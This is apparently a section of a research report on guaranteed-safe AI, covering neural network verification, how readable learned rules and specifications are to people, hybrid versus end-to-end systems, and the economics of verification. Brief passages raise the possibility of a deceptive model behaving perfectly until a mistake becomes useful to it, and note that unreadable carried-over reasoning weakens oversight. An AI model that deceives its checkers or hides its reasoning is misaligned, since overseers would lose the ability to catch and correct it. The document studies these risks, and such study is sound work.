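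Theory suggests that no method will work well on every network. Checking such a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no method is always fast unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Stronger lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so those bounds are no longer reliable. The refutation removes a reason for pessimism but doesn't provide a practical verifier. A method that takes 2^√n steps for n neurons is faster than any exponential method on large enough networks, but it would still need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a million neurons.

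### A certificate in one dimension

Engineers can often avoid analysing a whole network by proving one useful fact about the system it controls. They can do this with a Lyapunov function, as in the earlier power-grid example. A system with a single variable shows how this works.

Suppose a chemical reactor is x degrees away from its target temperature. Left alone, the error grows by 20% every minute. A small network corrects it by 0.7x, but the equipment can't heat or cool by more than 3 degrees a minute. So

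next x = 1.2x − (0.7x, limited to between −3 and 3)

A second network supplies the certificate, V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the size of the error. We want to prove that V shrinks by at least a tenth every minute whenever the reactor starts within 10 degrees of its target.

Checking five temperatures is enough to prove this, though testing a thousand without knowing the shape of the graphs wouldn't be. Between −10 and 10, the graphs of V(next x) and 0.9 × V(x) are made of straight lines, with corners only at 0 and at about ±4.3, where the equipment reaches its limit. If the first graph is no higher than the second at these three corners and the two ends, it can't be higher anywhere in between.

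| Error now | Error a minute later | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |

The same argument holds for negative errors by symmetry, which completes the proof. The proof does not cover a starting error of 16 degrees, because the error then grows to 16.2 and the reactor runs away.

For larger systems, one program trains the certificate network, and another searches for a state in which the condition fails. Each failure becomes a new training example, and the process repeats until the search proves that none remain. The search gets harder as the number of variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into 10 parts gives 10 regions for the reactor, which has one variable, but a million for a drone with six. Researchers have mostly verified such certificates for systems with few variables, while a national power grid has thousands.

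The certificate also depends on the figure of 20%. If the error really grows by 40% a minute, a reactor that starts 10 degrees too hot will be 11 degrees too hot a minute later.

### Does logic rule out verification?

Some critics argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others don't, such as never sending a password over the internet. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

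Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use related reasoning to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. A system is safe in their sense if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people accept that it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

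In the simplest version, a system called A receives a program and judges whether it always stops. Someone then writes a program G that works as follows:

1. G asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A answered yes, it would be wrong. So if A is safe, it never answers yes, and G stops. A human who accepts that A is safe can follow this short proof and solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI by this definition. Allowing A to give probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose stated probabilities only have to be accurate.

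The mathematics is right, but it is a weak objection to guaranteed safe AI. A verifier doesn't have to judge every program. It can decline to approve G without any loss, because G does nothing useful. The definition of AGI is also extremely strict, since a single contrived failure disqualifies a system that can do everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical systems may rely on looser definitions.

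Rice's theorem has the same limitation. It applies to methods that must work on all programs, but engineers can choose to write programs that are easy to verify. For instance, if every loop has a fixed maximum number of steps, the program always stops. The agents in Vero made such choices without being told to. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. The agents proved all 250 requirements for the simpler versions, compared with 201 for the originals.

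This reply leaves some difficulties unresolved. In Vero, the simpler algorithms were easier to verify but less efficient. A gatekeeper that approves only plans it can prove safe will also reject some that are both safe and valuable, and no theorem establishes how many.

A verifier also can't establish its own trustworthiness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. People need some outside reason to trust the verifier, such as its small size and long record of use. This matters most if an AI proposes to replace the verifier with a more powerful one.

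Finally, engineers can choose verifiable programs only when they, rather than the AI, decide which programs to run. A network that processes one image does a fixed amount of work, so in principle a verifier can settle any precise question about its output. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is much closer to the arbitrary programs in Rice's theorem, and no general method can predict everything it will do. Engineers can still confine the agent, as they confined the helicopter's camera, and prove which other parts of the system it can reach.

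## Can people still read learned rules and programs at realistic scale?

A proof lets people trust a program that nobody has read, provided somebody has read the specification and the world model. Defenders of symbolic designs usually assume that people can read both. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic parts as a way to turn a "black box" into a "glass box", where auditors can reconstruct which rules led to a decision.

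Researchers have often claimed, without testing it, that people can easily interpret formal specifications. *STL* reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal-logic specifications. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret one.

### Following, predicting and finding errors

Understanding a model can mean being able to carry out its steps by hand on a given case, predict its output for a new case, or notice when an output is wrong. With the burglar-alarm program, almost anyone can follow the rules from a burglary to Mary's phone call, and predict that she won't call if she doesn't hear the alarm. To find the error in the last rule, they also need to know that people sometimes hear alarms and ignore them, which isn't in the program.

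Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed that seeing a model's formula can help people predict its output but make its errors harder to find. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, while others saw only its predictions.

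People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But they didn't follow the model's good predictions more closely than people who saw no formula, and seeing a formula made people worse at correcting bad predictions. For example, the two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't.

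The researchers suspect that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw a formula also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimate first. The participants were members of the public, and a property expert might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. Still, the formula was much simpler than any realistic world model.

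### How a program learns a rule

In inductive logic programming, a learning program receives true examples, false examples and background facts. It searches for rules that imply all the true examples and none of the false ones. Real data contain exceptions, so many rule learners accept rules that are only usually right.

AnyBURL, the program that learns rules from biomedical databases, is one of these. It works on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) explains that it starts from a path of linked facts and generalises. For instance, it might find that Anna speaks English and lives in London. Replacing Anna with a variable gives

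speaks(X, English) ← livesIn(X, London)

AnyBURL then measures the rule's confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct in the graph. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) gives the example of a rule that if a drug is associated with a fast heartbeat, it is also associated with low blood pressure. This held in 150 of 238 cases, so the confidence is 63%. Anyone can read the rule, but the rule alone doesn't show whether such drugs treat or cause low blood pressure, or why it fails in the other 88 cases.

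### Five million readable rules

*On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) lists how many rules AnyBURL learned from four graphs commonly used for testing.

| Knowledge graph | Rules learned |
|---|---|
| WNRR | 97,329 |
| FB15k-237 | 5,084,903 |
| Yago3-10 | 6,692,784 |
| Codex-M | 7,409,385 |

FB15k-237 describes only about 15,000 things. A person reading one rule every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about seven years to read the rules learned from it.

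Even then, the reader wouldn't know what the rules predict together. In an example from Betz and colleagues, three rules suggest that Anna works for Google. She was an intern there (confidence 0.64), she studied in the city where it is located (0.44), and her university cooperates with it (0.41). If the system uses only the most confident rule, the prediction scores 0.64. If it treats the rules as independent evidence, the score is

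1 − 0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59 = 0.88

The second figure is probably too high. Universities tend to cooperate with nearby companies, so two of the rules partly repeat each other. With millions of rules, nobody can check all the overlaps by hand.

A single prediction is much easier to check. Betz and colleagues scored each method by the rank it gave the right answer (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), averaged over all questions. On FB15k-237, using every rule that applied scored 0.333, and using only the five highest-confidence rules scored 0.347. A doctor checking one suggested drug can therefore read five rules, and the system loses no accuracy by using only those. A safety auditor has a harder job, because other predictions depend on other rules, and the auditor needs to know what the system will do in cases that haven't come up yet.

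Learning fewer rules in the first place seems to reduce accuracy. AMIE3, which learned fewer rules than AnyBURL, scored at most 0.292 on FB15k-237, while AnyBURL's rules scored 0.349 under the best simple method of combining them. On Yago3-10 the scores were 0.479 and 0.568. This comparison is only a rough measure of the effect of learning fewer rules, because the two programs also search for rules in different ways.

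### Chains, exceptions and missing names

AnyBURL's rules are easy to follow partly because the system never uses one rule's conclusion as the starting point for another. A program that chains rules together can be much shorter, but readers have more chances to make a mistake. Someone who follows each step correctly 95% of the time will get through a ten-step chain without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

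Exceptions cause a similar problem. Suppose a hospital's rule is to give a certain drug for an infection, with ten exceptions for allergies, pregnancy, other medicines and so on. Each may or may not apply to a patient, so there are 1,024 combinations. If the exceptions are in different parts of the program, someone who reads only the main rule won't know what it does. AnyBURL avoids this by leaving exceptions out, so they only lower a rule's confidence, but a safety guarantee can't leave them out.

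Learned programs can also contain invented predicates. These are new symbols that a learning program creates for combinations of conditions, often to make its rules shorter. Nobody has chosen names for them, so the program labels them automatically. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) gives a learned strategy for winning noughts and crosses in two moves. With the other names simplified, it is:

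```
win_2(Board, Next) :- move(Board, Next), win_2_1(Next).
win_2_1(Board) :- pairs(Board, x, 2), pairs(Board, o, 0).
```

A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The invented predicate `win_2_1` therefore describes a fork, in which X threatens to win in two places and O threatens nothing, so O can block only one of the threats. The strategy for winning in three moves gives the reader a lot to keep track of, even though this is a children's game. It adds five more rules, including `win_3_1` to `win_3_4`, and the last of these refers back to `win_2`.

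### Can people learn from the rules?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a way to measure whether people understand what a machine has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three standards. A weak learner improves with data, and a strong learner also expresses its results in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people its results, so that they do better than they would by studying the data themselves.

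Stephen Muggleton and co-workers were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning, in 2018. They tested 43 students with logic programming experience. The students saw data about invented chemicals that followed a hidden rule with the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y". The researchers asked 22 students to work out the rule, and only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.8 out of 7 questions correctly. After they saw the four short rules a learning program had found, their average rose to 5.2.

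This is good evidence that learned rules can teach people something they couldn't find alone, at least when the rules are short and the readers have training. In another experiment by the same team, 78 students read programs about family relationships. Students who worked out a meaningful name for a program answered more questions about it correctly, though perhaps only because they already understood it better. Adding a helper predicate that meant "parent" didn't help in general. The students had most trouble with "ancestor", a short program that refers to itself, so a program's length is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to read.

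Learned rules can also make people perform worse. Lun Ai, Muggleton and others turned the noughts-and-crosses strategy into explanations in words and pictures. They found no consistent effect in three early trials, perhaps because many adults already knew the game well. They then disguised the game as one about capturing islands and tested people recruited online. They analysed results from 58 people with average starting scores, half of whom received explanations during training.

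In positions that a player could win in two moves, people given explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). In positions that took three moves, the explanations made people do worse (p = 0.005). The researchers propose a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves more effort than it requires. When people described their own three-move strategies, online participants seldom covered more than two of the program's rules, and students seldom more than four. These limits are uncertain because there were only 13 students, but realistic models far exceed them.

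### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity matter most. The researchers wrote sets of rules about the food or medicines suitable for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one they were given, or decide whether changing one fact would change the result. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for long breaks.

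Defining more new concepts could add about 20 seconds to the time people took to answer, and lengthening the set of rules could add about 10. Repeating the same terms in more rules made little difference. Surprisingly, people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out. They may have spent the extra time looking for the definition.

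The extra complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, but participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, and the largest sets had only ten main rules. The kind of question mattered more, and people made the most mistakes when they had to decide whether a changed fact would change the result. Safety reviewers have to answer this kind of question, for example when they ask what a pump would do if its sensor failed.

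### Smaller modules and automatic summaries

Dividing a program into modules should help, because readers can learn one part before the next. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood learned concepts better when the concepts were presented in order of increasing complexity. Some people also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. This is compatible with the finding that named concepts slow people down. Learning a module is probably worth the effort if the reader will see it many times, but not if they only have to check a single decision.

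Language models can give invented predicates sensible names and summarise whole programs. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether such summaries help. A learning program found a strategy for locating faults in electrical circuits, in which the best test rules out about half of the possible faults whatever the result. Two small coding models explained the learned program, a larger model summarised their explanations, and three models graded the summaries.

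The grading models rated these explanations above the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. But when 144 people tried to choose the best test, those who read the automatic explanations did no better than those who had none. Short explanations by experts seemed to help people who started with higher scores, but that result comes from a later analysis of subgroups and needs confirmation.

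Some of the highly graded explanations were also unfaithful to the program. For one of the three tasks, they made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. Experts removed these before the experiment, so such mistakes don't explain why the automatic explanations failed to help. Ai and colleagues blame the explanations' length and complexity, which the grading models didn't penalise.

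The language models in this study are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but engineers still need to measure whether a summary is faithful. They could ask people to predict the program's outputs from the summary alone, then compare their predictions with the actual outputs. To check the name "fork", a computer could generate every possible noughts and crosses board and test whether `win_2_1` is true exactly when X has a fork. This check is easy because "fork" has an exact definition, which nobody has for a name such as "patient at risk".

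### Reading only the specification

A strong reply from advocates of the middle position is that a small checker leaves people with only the specification to read. For the compression library zlib, the specification is mainly a single line.

The reply makes it more important that people can read the specifications. Ammann writes in her plan for ARIA that, as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *STL* tested how well people read specifications, with discouraging results. Its 62 participants each judged 30 specifications for a robot team in a game of capture the flag. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plans that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it.

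On average, participants were right 45% of the time, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This is the worst mistake for safety, because it means approving a specification that permits the bad outcome. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Showing the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

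Experience with formal methods improved people's scores somewhat, but experienced participants tended to be overconfident. In an earlier study that *STL* cites, students on a specification course did better with another formal language, so training helps. But their scores fell from 89% on recognising symbols to 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. People may also do better judging examples instead of formulas, as developers using Lahiri's TiCoder did when they evaluated AI-written code.

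The specifications in the capture-the-flag test contained at most 49 symbols, but one for a payment system could fill hundreds of pages. Ammann wants software that directs reviewers to the places where their attention matters most and records where each choice came from. She hopes a small team could then audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. In the apartment experiments, pointing out unusual cases helped people correct mistakes, which gives some reason to expect this approach to help. But the software has to identify the unusual cases correctly, and a reviewer who relies on it may miss anything it doesn't flag.

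### World models still need readers

Reading only the specification works best when it describes everything that matters, as with zlib. Reading the specification isn't enough for a guarantee about the physical world, because a proof checker can't detect whether the insulin pump's model of the patient left out the effect of alcohol. A doctor might notice the omission in a one-page list of causes, but probably not in thousands of lines of code.

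Comparing the model's predictions with measurements can replace some of the reading, though it may miss rare events. AI-written world models are programs, so people can at least search them for a particular cause. But the model of *Montezuma's Revenge* combined hundreds of small programs. As with the rules about Anna's job, a reader could understand each one and still not know what they predict together.

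Suppose a world model contains 20 dangerous omissions, and a careful expert has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A second, equally good expert working independently would raise that chance to about 82%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Human review can therefore make a world model much better and still leave the risk far above the one-in-a-million levels that advocates of guaranteed safe AI have in mind.

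Engineers can make the review easier by using a shorter, cruder model, but it will reject more safe plans. For the car following another on a motorway, two braking limits and the laws of motion fit on one page, and an expert can question each assumption.

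## Do hybrid systems keep up with end-to-end neural ones?

The bitter lesson suggests that end-to-end systems will outperform hybrids, in which case few people would choose hybrids for their safety. Recent results in mathematics, puzzles, planning and driving provide some evidence about this.

Hybrids have already beaten end-to-end neural systems under Chiatti and colleagues' broad definition, which includes language models that call a Python interpreter. A more informative question is which part of each system is symbolic and how well the system would do without that part.

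### Mathematics

Hybrid systems were the first to do well at olympiad mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two Google DeepMind systems together scored one point below the gold level, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). One of them, AlphaGeometry 2, uses a neural language model to guide a symbolic engine that deduces facts about a diagram.

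The other, AlphaProof, depended on Lean even more heavily. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean. A neural network then tried to prove the statements, Lean checked the attempts, and training reinforced the ones that worked. Without Lean, the network would have had no reliable signal to learn from. A poor translation did little harm at this stage, because the network could still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement. When AlphaProof faced a hard competition problem, it generated variants of the problem and trained on them before trying again.

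A year later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each reached gold by solving five problems for full credit in ordinary language, with no formal stage. A Lean-based system called Aristotle also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. *Aristotle* (2025) explains that the system reasons informally to propose intermediate results, translates them into Lean and searches for formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean-based systems solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and a third solved 11.

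| System | Neural part | What the symbolic part does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Guides the search | Deduces facts about the diagram |
| AlphaProof | Proposes proof steps | Lean provides the training signal, guides the search and certifies the proof |
| Gemini Deep Think, OpenAI's 2025 model | Writes the whole solution | None |
| Aristotle | Plans in ordinary language, then proposes formal steps | Lean guides the search and certifies the proof |

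General language models have since solved research problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on a puzzle competition.

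These results don't show how much a proof checker helped. A model can test each intermediate result in Lean as it works, or find the whole argument in ordinary language and translate it into Lean afterwards, and the finished certificate looks the same either way. The checker's role is clearer in the large formalisation projects, such as the one for Fermat's Last Theorem. There, Lean's error messages guided the agents as they wrote, but mathematicians had found the underlying proof long before.

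Hybrids have therefore kept up in mathematics, partly by using general models for more of the reasoning. Mathematics also suits them best, because its problems are stated exactly.

### Grid puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test how well a system works out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Engineers can't program the rules in advance because every puzzle has a different one.

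Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tests how far a solver can get without a neural network. Their solver, AlexNot, evolves short programs and prefers those that describe the examples most compactly. People can read every step of its reasoning. The other entries below come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests; from its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*; and from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

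| Entry on ARC-AGI-2 | How it finds the rule | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | Neural network | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Eric Pang, 2025 | Language model writes Python programs | 26.0% | about $4 |
| Jeremy Berman, 2025 | Language model writes instructions in English | 29.4% | about $30 |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with custom prompts and code | 75% | under $8 |

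AlexNot and Poetiq used public puzzles and the others used hidden ones, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, AlexNot reached more than half of NVARC's score at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. When Case and Danger combined the two systems, the score rose to 31.5%. They present AlexNot as evidence that symbols can add something to neural networks, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

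Berman moved in the other direction. In 2024 his system evolved Python programs and scored 53.6% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 he switched to English instructions, which slightly outscored Pang's programs on ARC-AGI-2 but cost much more. English can describe a vague pattern that is awkward to program, but a computer can't run the instructions exactly, so a language model has to interpret them.

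Small neural networks are cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. But Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7%, above AlexNot and NVARC combined.

Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%. Faisal credits the year's progress to both symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to the puzzle it is solving, so the result doesn't clearly favor either hybrid or end-to-end neural systems.

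### Games and planning

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, also tests planning. Leading models scored below 1% when it appeared in March 2026. Within months, systems that write an explicit model of each game had almost solved the public games, but so had systems that don't.

| System | What supports the language model | Games | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam, May | Six agents that share a world model written as code | Public | 38.1% | $18,000 |
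| Rodionov, July | World model in Python, checked against past moves | Public | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict, July | Full record of the game, which every proposed rule must fit | Public | 99.9% | $654 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Notes that the model chooses to keep | Hidden | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its own earlier reasoning | Hidden | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first two rows differ widely, so writing a world model in code doesn't guarantee a good score. The entries also used different language models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

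Changes that add no symbolic components can matter just as much. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting the model inside an agent system. Anyone who compares a bare model with an elaborate hybrid may therefore mistake the effect of better memory for the effect of the symbolic components.

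According to ARC Prize, Astra also described the games with logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking their state and planning moves. It still counts as an end-to-end system because no engineer specified those rules. Symbols seem useful for planning, but people may not have to supply them.

That helps safety less than it might seem. In the cheaper and more successful setup, Astra carried its reasoning from move to move in a form that outsiders can't read. When it could keep only notes, its score fell by 37 points. Faisal reports similar gaps between the two setups for newer models: 100% and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 97.5% and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Part of the difference comes from how the setups handle long conversations, but it suggests that requiring AI systems to keep only readable records could greatly reduce their performance.

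Classical planners offer a more direct comparison. These programs take a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it causes, and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. For a robot, "unlock the door" might require that it holds the key and stands at the door. A language model can choose the robot's actions itself, or it can write the list and leave the search to the planner. In the second case, the plan is correct as long as the model has written the list correctly.

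Leaving the search to a program worked better in the earlier experiments with Sokoban and board games, which used older language models. Astra's results suggest that newer models need less of this help. A planner's search can still be checked step by step, which is a reason to keep it even if it no longer improves the score.

### Driving

A modular self-driving car has separate components that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. An end-to-end car uses one network to turn camera images into steering and braking. Engineers can easily add a rule to a modular car, such as a minimum distance between the planned path and any detected person.

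Modules alone don't make a car's behaviour provable, though, because they may all be neural networks. Chiatti and colleagues also point out that companies usually optimise modules separately and then combine them ad hoc. Errors can therefore spread from one module to the next, and nobody can guarantee what the whole system will do.

Crash statistics don't reveal which design is safer, because companies drive on different roads. Here is an example with invented numbers:

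| | Crashes per million km, motorway | Crashes per million km, city | Share of driving in cities | Crashes per million km, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular car | 1 | 4 | 90% | 3.7 |
| End-to-end car | 2 | 5 | 10% | 2.3 |

The modular car is safer on both kinds of road, but its overall figure is worse because it drives mostly in cities. Differences in sensors can also distort the comparison. If the modular car has laser sensors and the other has only cameras, the lasers may explain the difference in safety. A supervising driver who takes over in time also affects the results by preventing a crash that would otherwise count against the software.

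Serious crashes are also rare. By the earlier rule for tests without failures, showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million kilometres requires driving about 300 million kilometres without a death. Companies would probably change the software several times before driving that far. A fairer test would put both designs in the same car, with the same sensors, and run them through the same recorded and simulated situations.

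A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 illustrates another drawback of caution. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on because the traffic signals were out. So many needed help at once that they seem to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff, and Waymo suspended its service that day. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car, but many stopped cars can block traffic across a city. The backup controller in a GS AI design could have the same effect if its specification covered only collisions.

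### Losing the contest and losing the job

The evidence is fairly strong that hybrids lose to end-to-end neural systems as designs for general intelligence. General models won Olympiad gold without a formal stage, and Astra mastered unfamiliar games without a world model supplied by its engineers. ARIA cancelled a programme to train specialised AI because general models were learning the same skills. Skeptics sometimes merge this claim with a separate one, that symbolic checkers will become useless.

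Checkers are still useful for catching errors, even as neural systems become more productive. If AI systems write more code and mathematics than people can read, the need for automatic checks grows. Even Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who calls a switch to verified software uncompetitive in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, wants to keep using formal verification.

Checkers could still lose much of their value if general models made so few mistakes that checking rarely found one. People would then have good reason to stop checking a model they trusted, but not one that might deceive them, because a hostile model could behave perfectly until a mistake became useful to it.

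### What it costs to accept only verified outputs

Verification can have few drawbacks where exact specifications exist, and it sometimes improves performance. For example, a correct specification helped Claude Opus 4.8 fix more bugs. More often, verification limits what can be delivered or adds work and delay. The best agent in the Vero test fully proved only 27 of 43 projects, so a customer who insisted on complete proofs would have gone without the other 16. Engineers also have to write the specification and revise it when the product changes, and control systems in cars and power grids leave little time for a proof.

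Whether this price is worth paying depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose an AI attempts 100 tasks, each worth $100 if it succeeds. Without verification, it gets 95 right and five wrong, and nobody notices the errors in time. With verification, it delivers 75 correct results and declines the rest. If W is the cost of one mistake, the values are

unverified: 95 × $100 − 5 × W
verified: 75 × $100

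The two are equal when W is $400. Verification is therefore worthwhile for an AI that issues bank transfers, if a wrong transfer costs $1,000, but not for one that drafts advertisements. This comparison favors verification by assuming that the specification and world model leave nothing out. However, it also slightly understates the value of verification, because people could do the 25 declined tasks themselves.

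Industries where failures are expensive are therefore the most likely customers. Carchidi argues that neural networks have had little success in safety-critical work because their developers can't guarantee accurate and consistent performance. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neurosymbolic systems for such work, and to spend another $80–100 million on a research institute. Amazon already sells automated reasoning to companies with strict rules, and ARIA pays for verified security software.

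Demand for mathematical guarantees may be weaker than Carchidi's argument implies, though. Driverless cars, his example of an unreliable system, already carry passengers in several cities, where regulators accepted testing and operating records instead. Other industries may accept the same, especially if the unverified product is much better.

### Could rules or liability change the outcome?

A company may skip worthwhile verification because other people bear the cost of its mistakes. In the example with $1,000 mistakes, the system is worth $7,500 to society with verification and $4,500 without it. But if the company pays only 30% of the damage, it earns $9,500 − $1,500 = $8,000 without verification, so it will choose the unverified system. Verification becomes more profitable once courts make the company pay more than 40%.

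Liability works less well for the disasters that most worry advocates of GS AI. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs ten times its assets or a thousand times. Courts may also struggle to determine which AI system caused the harm. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large losses, because insurers could charge less for verified systems. For the largest risks, governments would probably have to require evidence of safety before anyone used a system.

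Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose that, above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, to standards at least as strict as those for today's critical infrastructure. Such a rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of verification, since every company it covers would have to verify its systems, though companies in other countries might not.

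Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that GS AI could plausibly remain competitive with systems that have no guarantees. The results in mathematics support this, and the results in software partly support it. For physical systems there is little evidence either way, because nobody has yet built a full GS AI system for a power grid or a city street and compared it with the best neural alternative. The claim has no support in open-ended work such as conversation, since even advocates don't expect to write the specifications.
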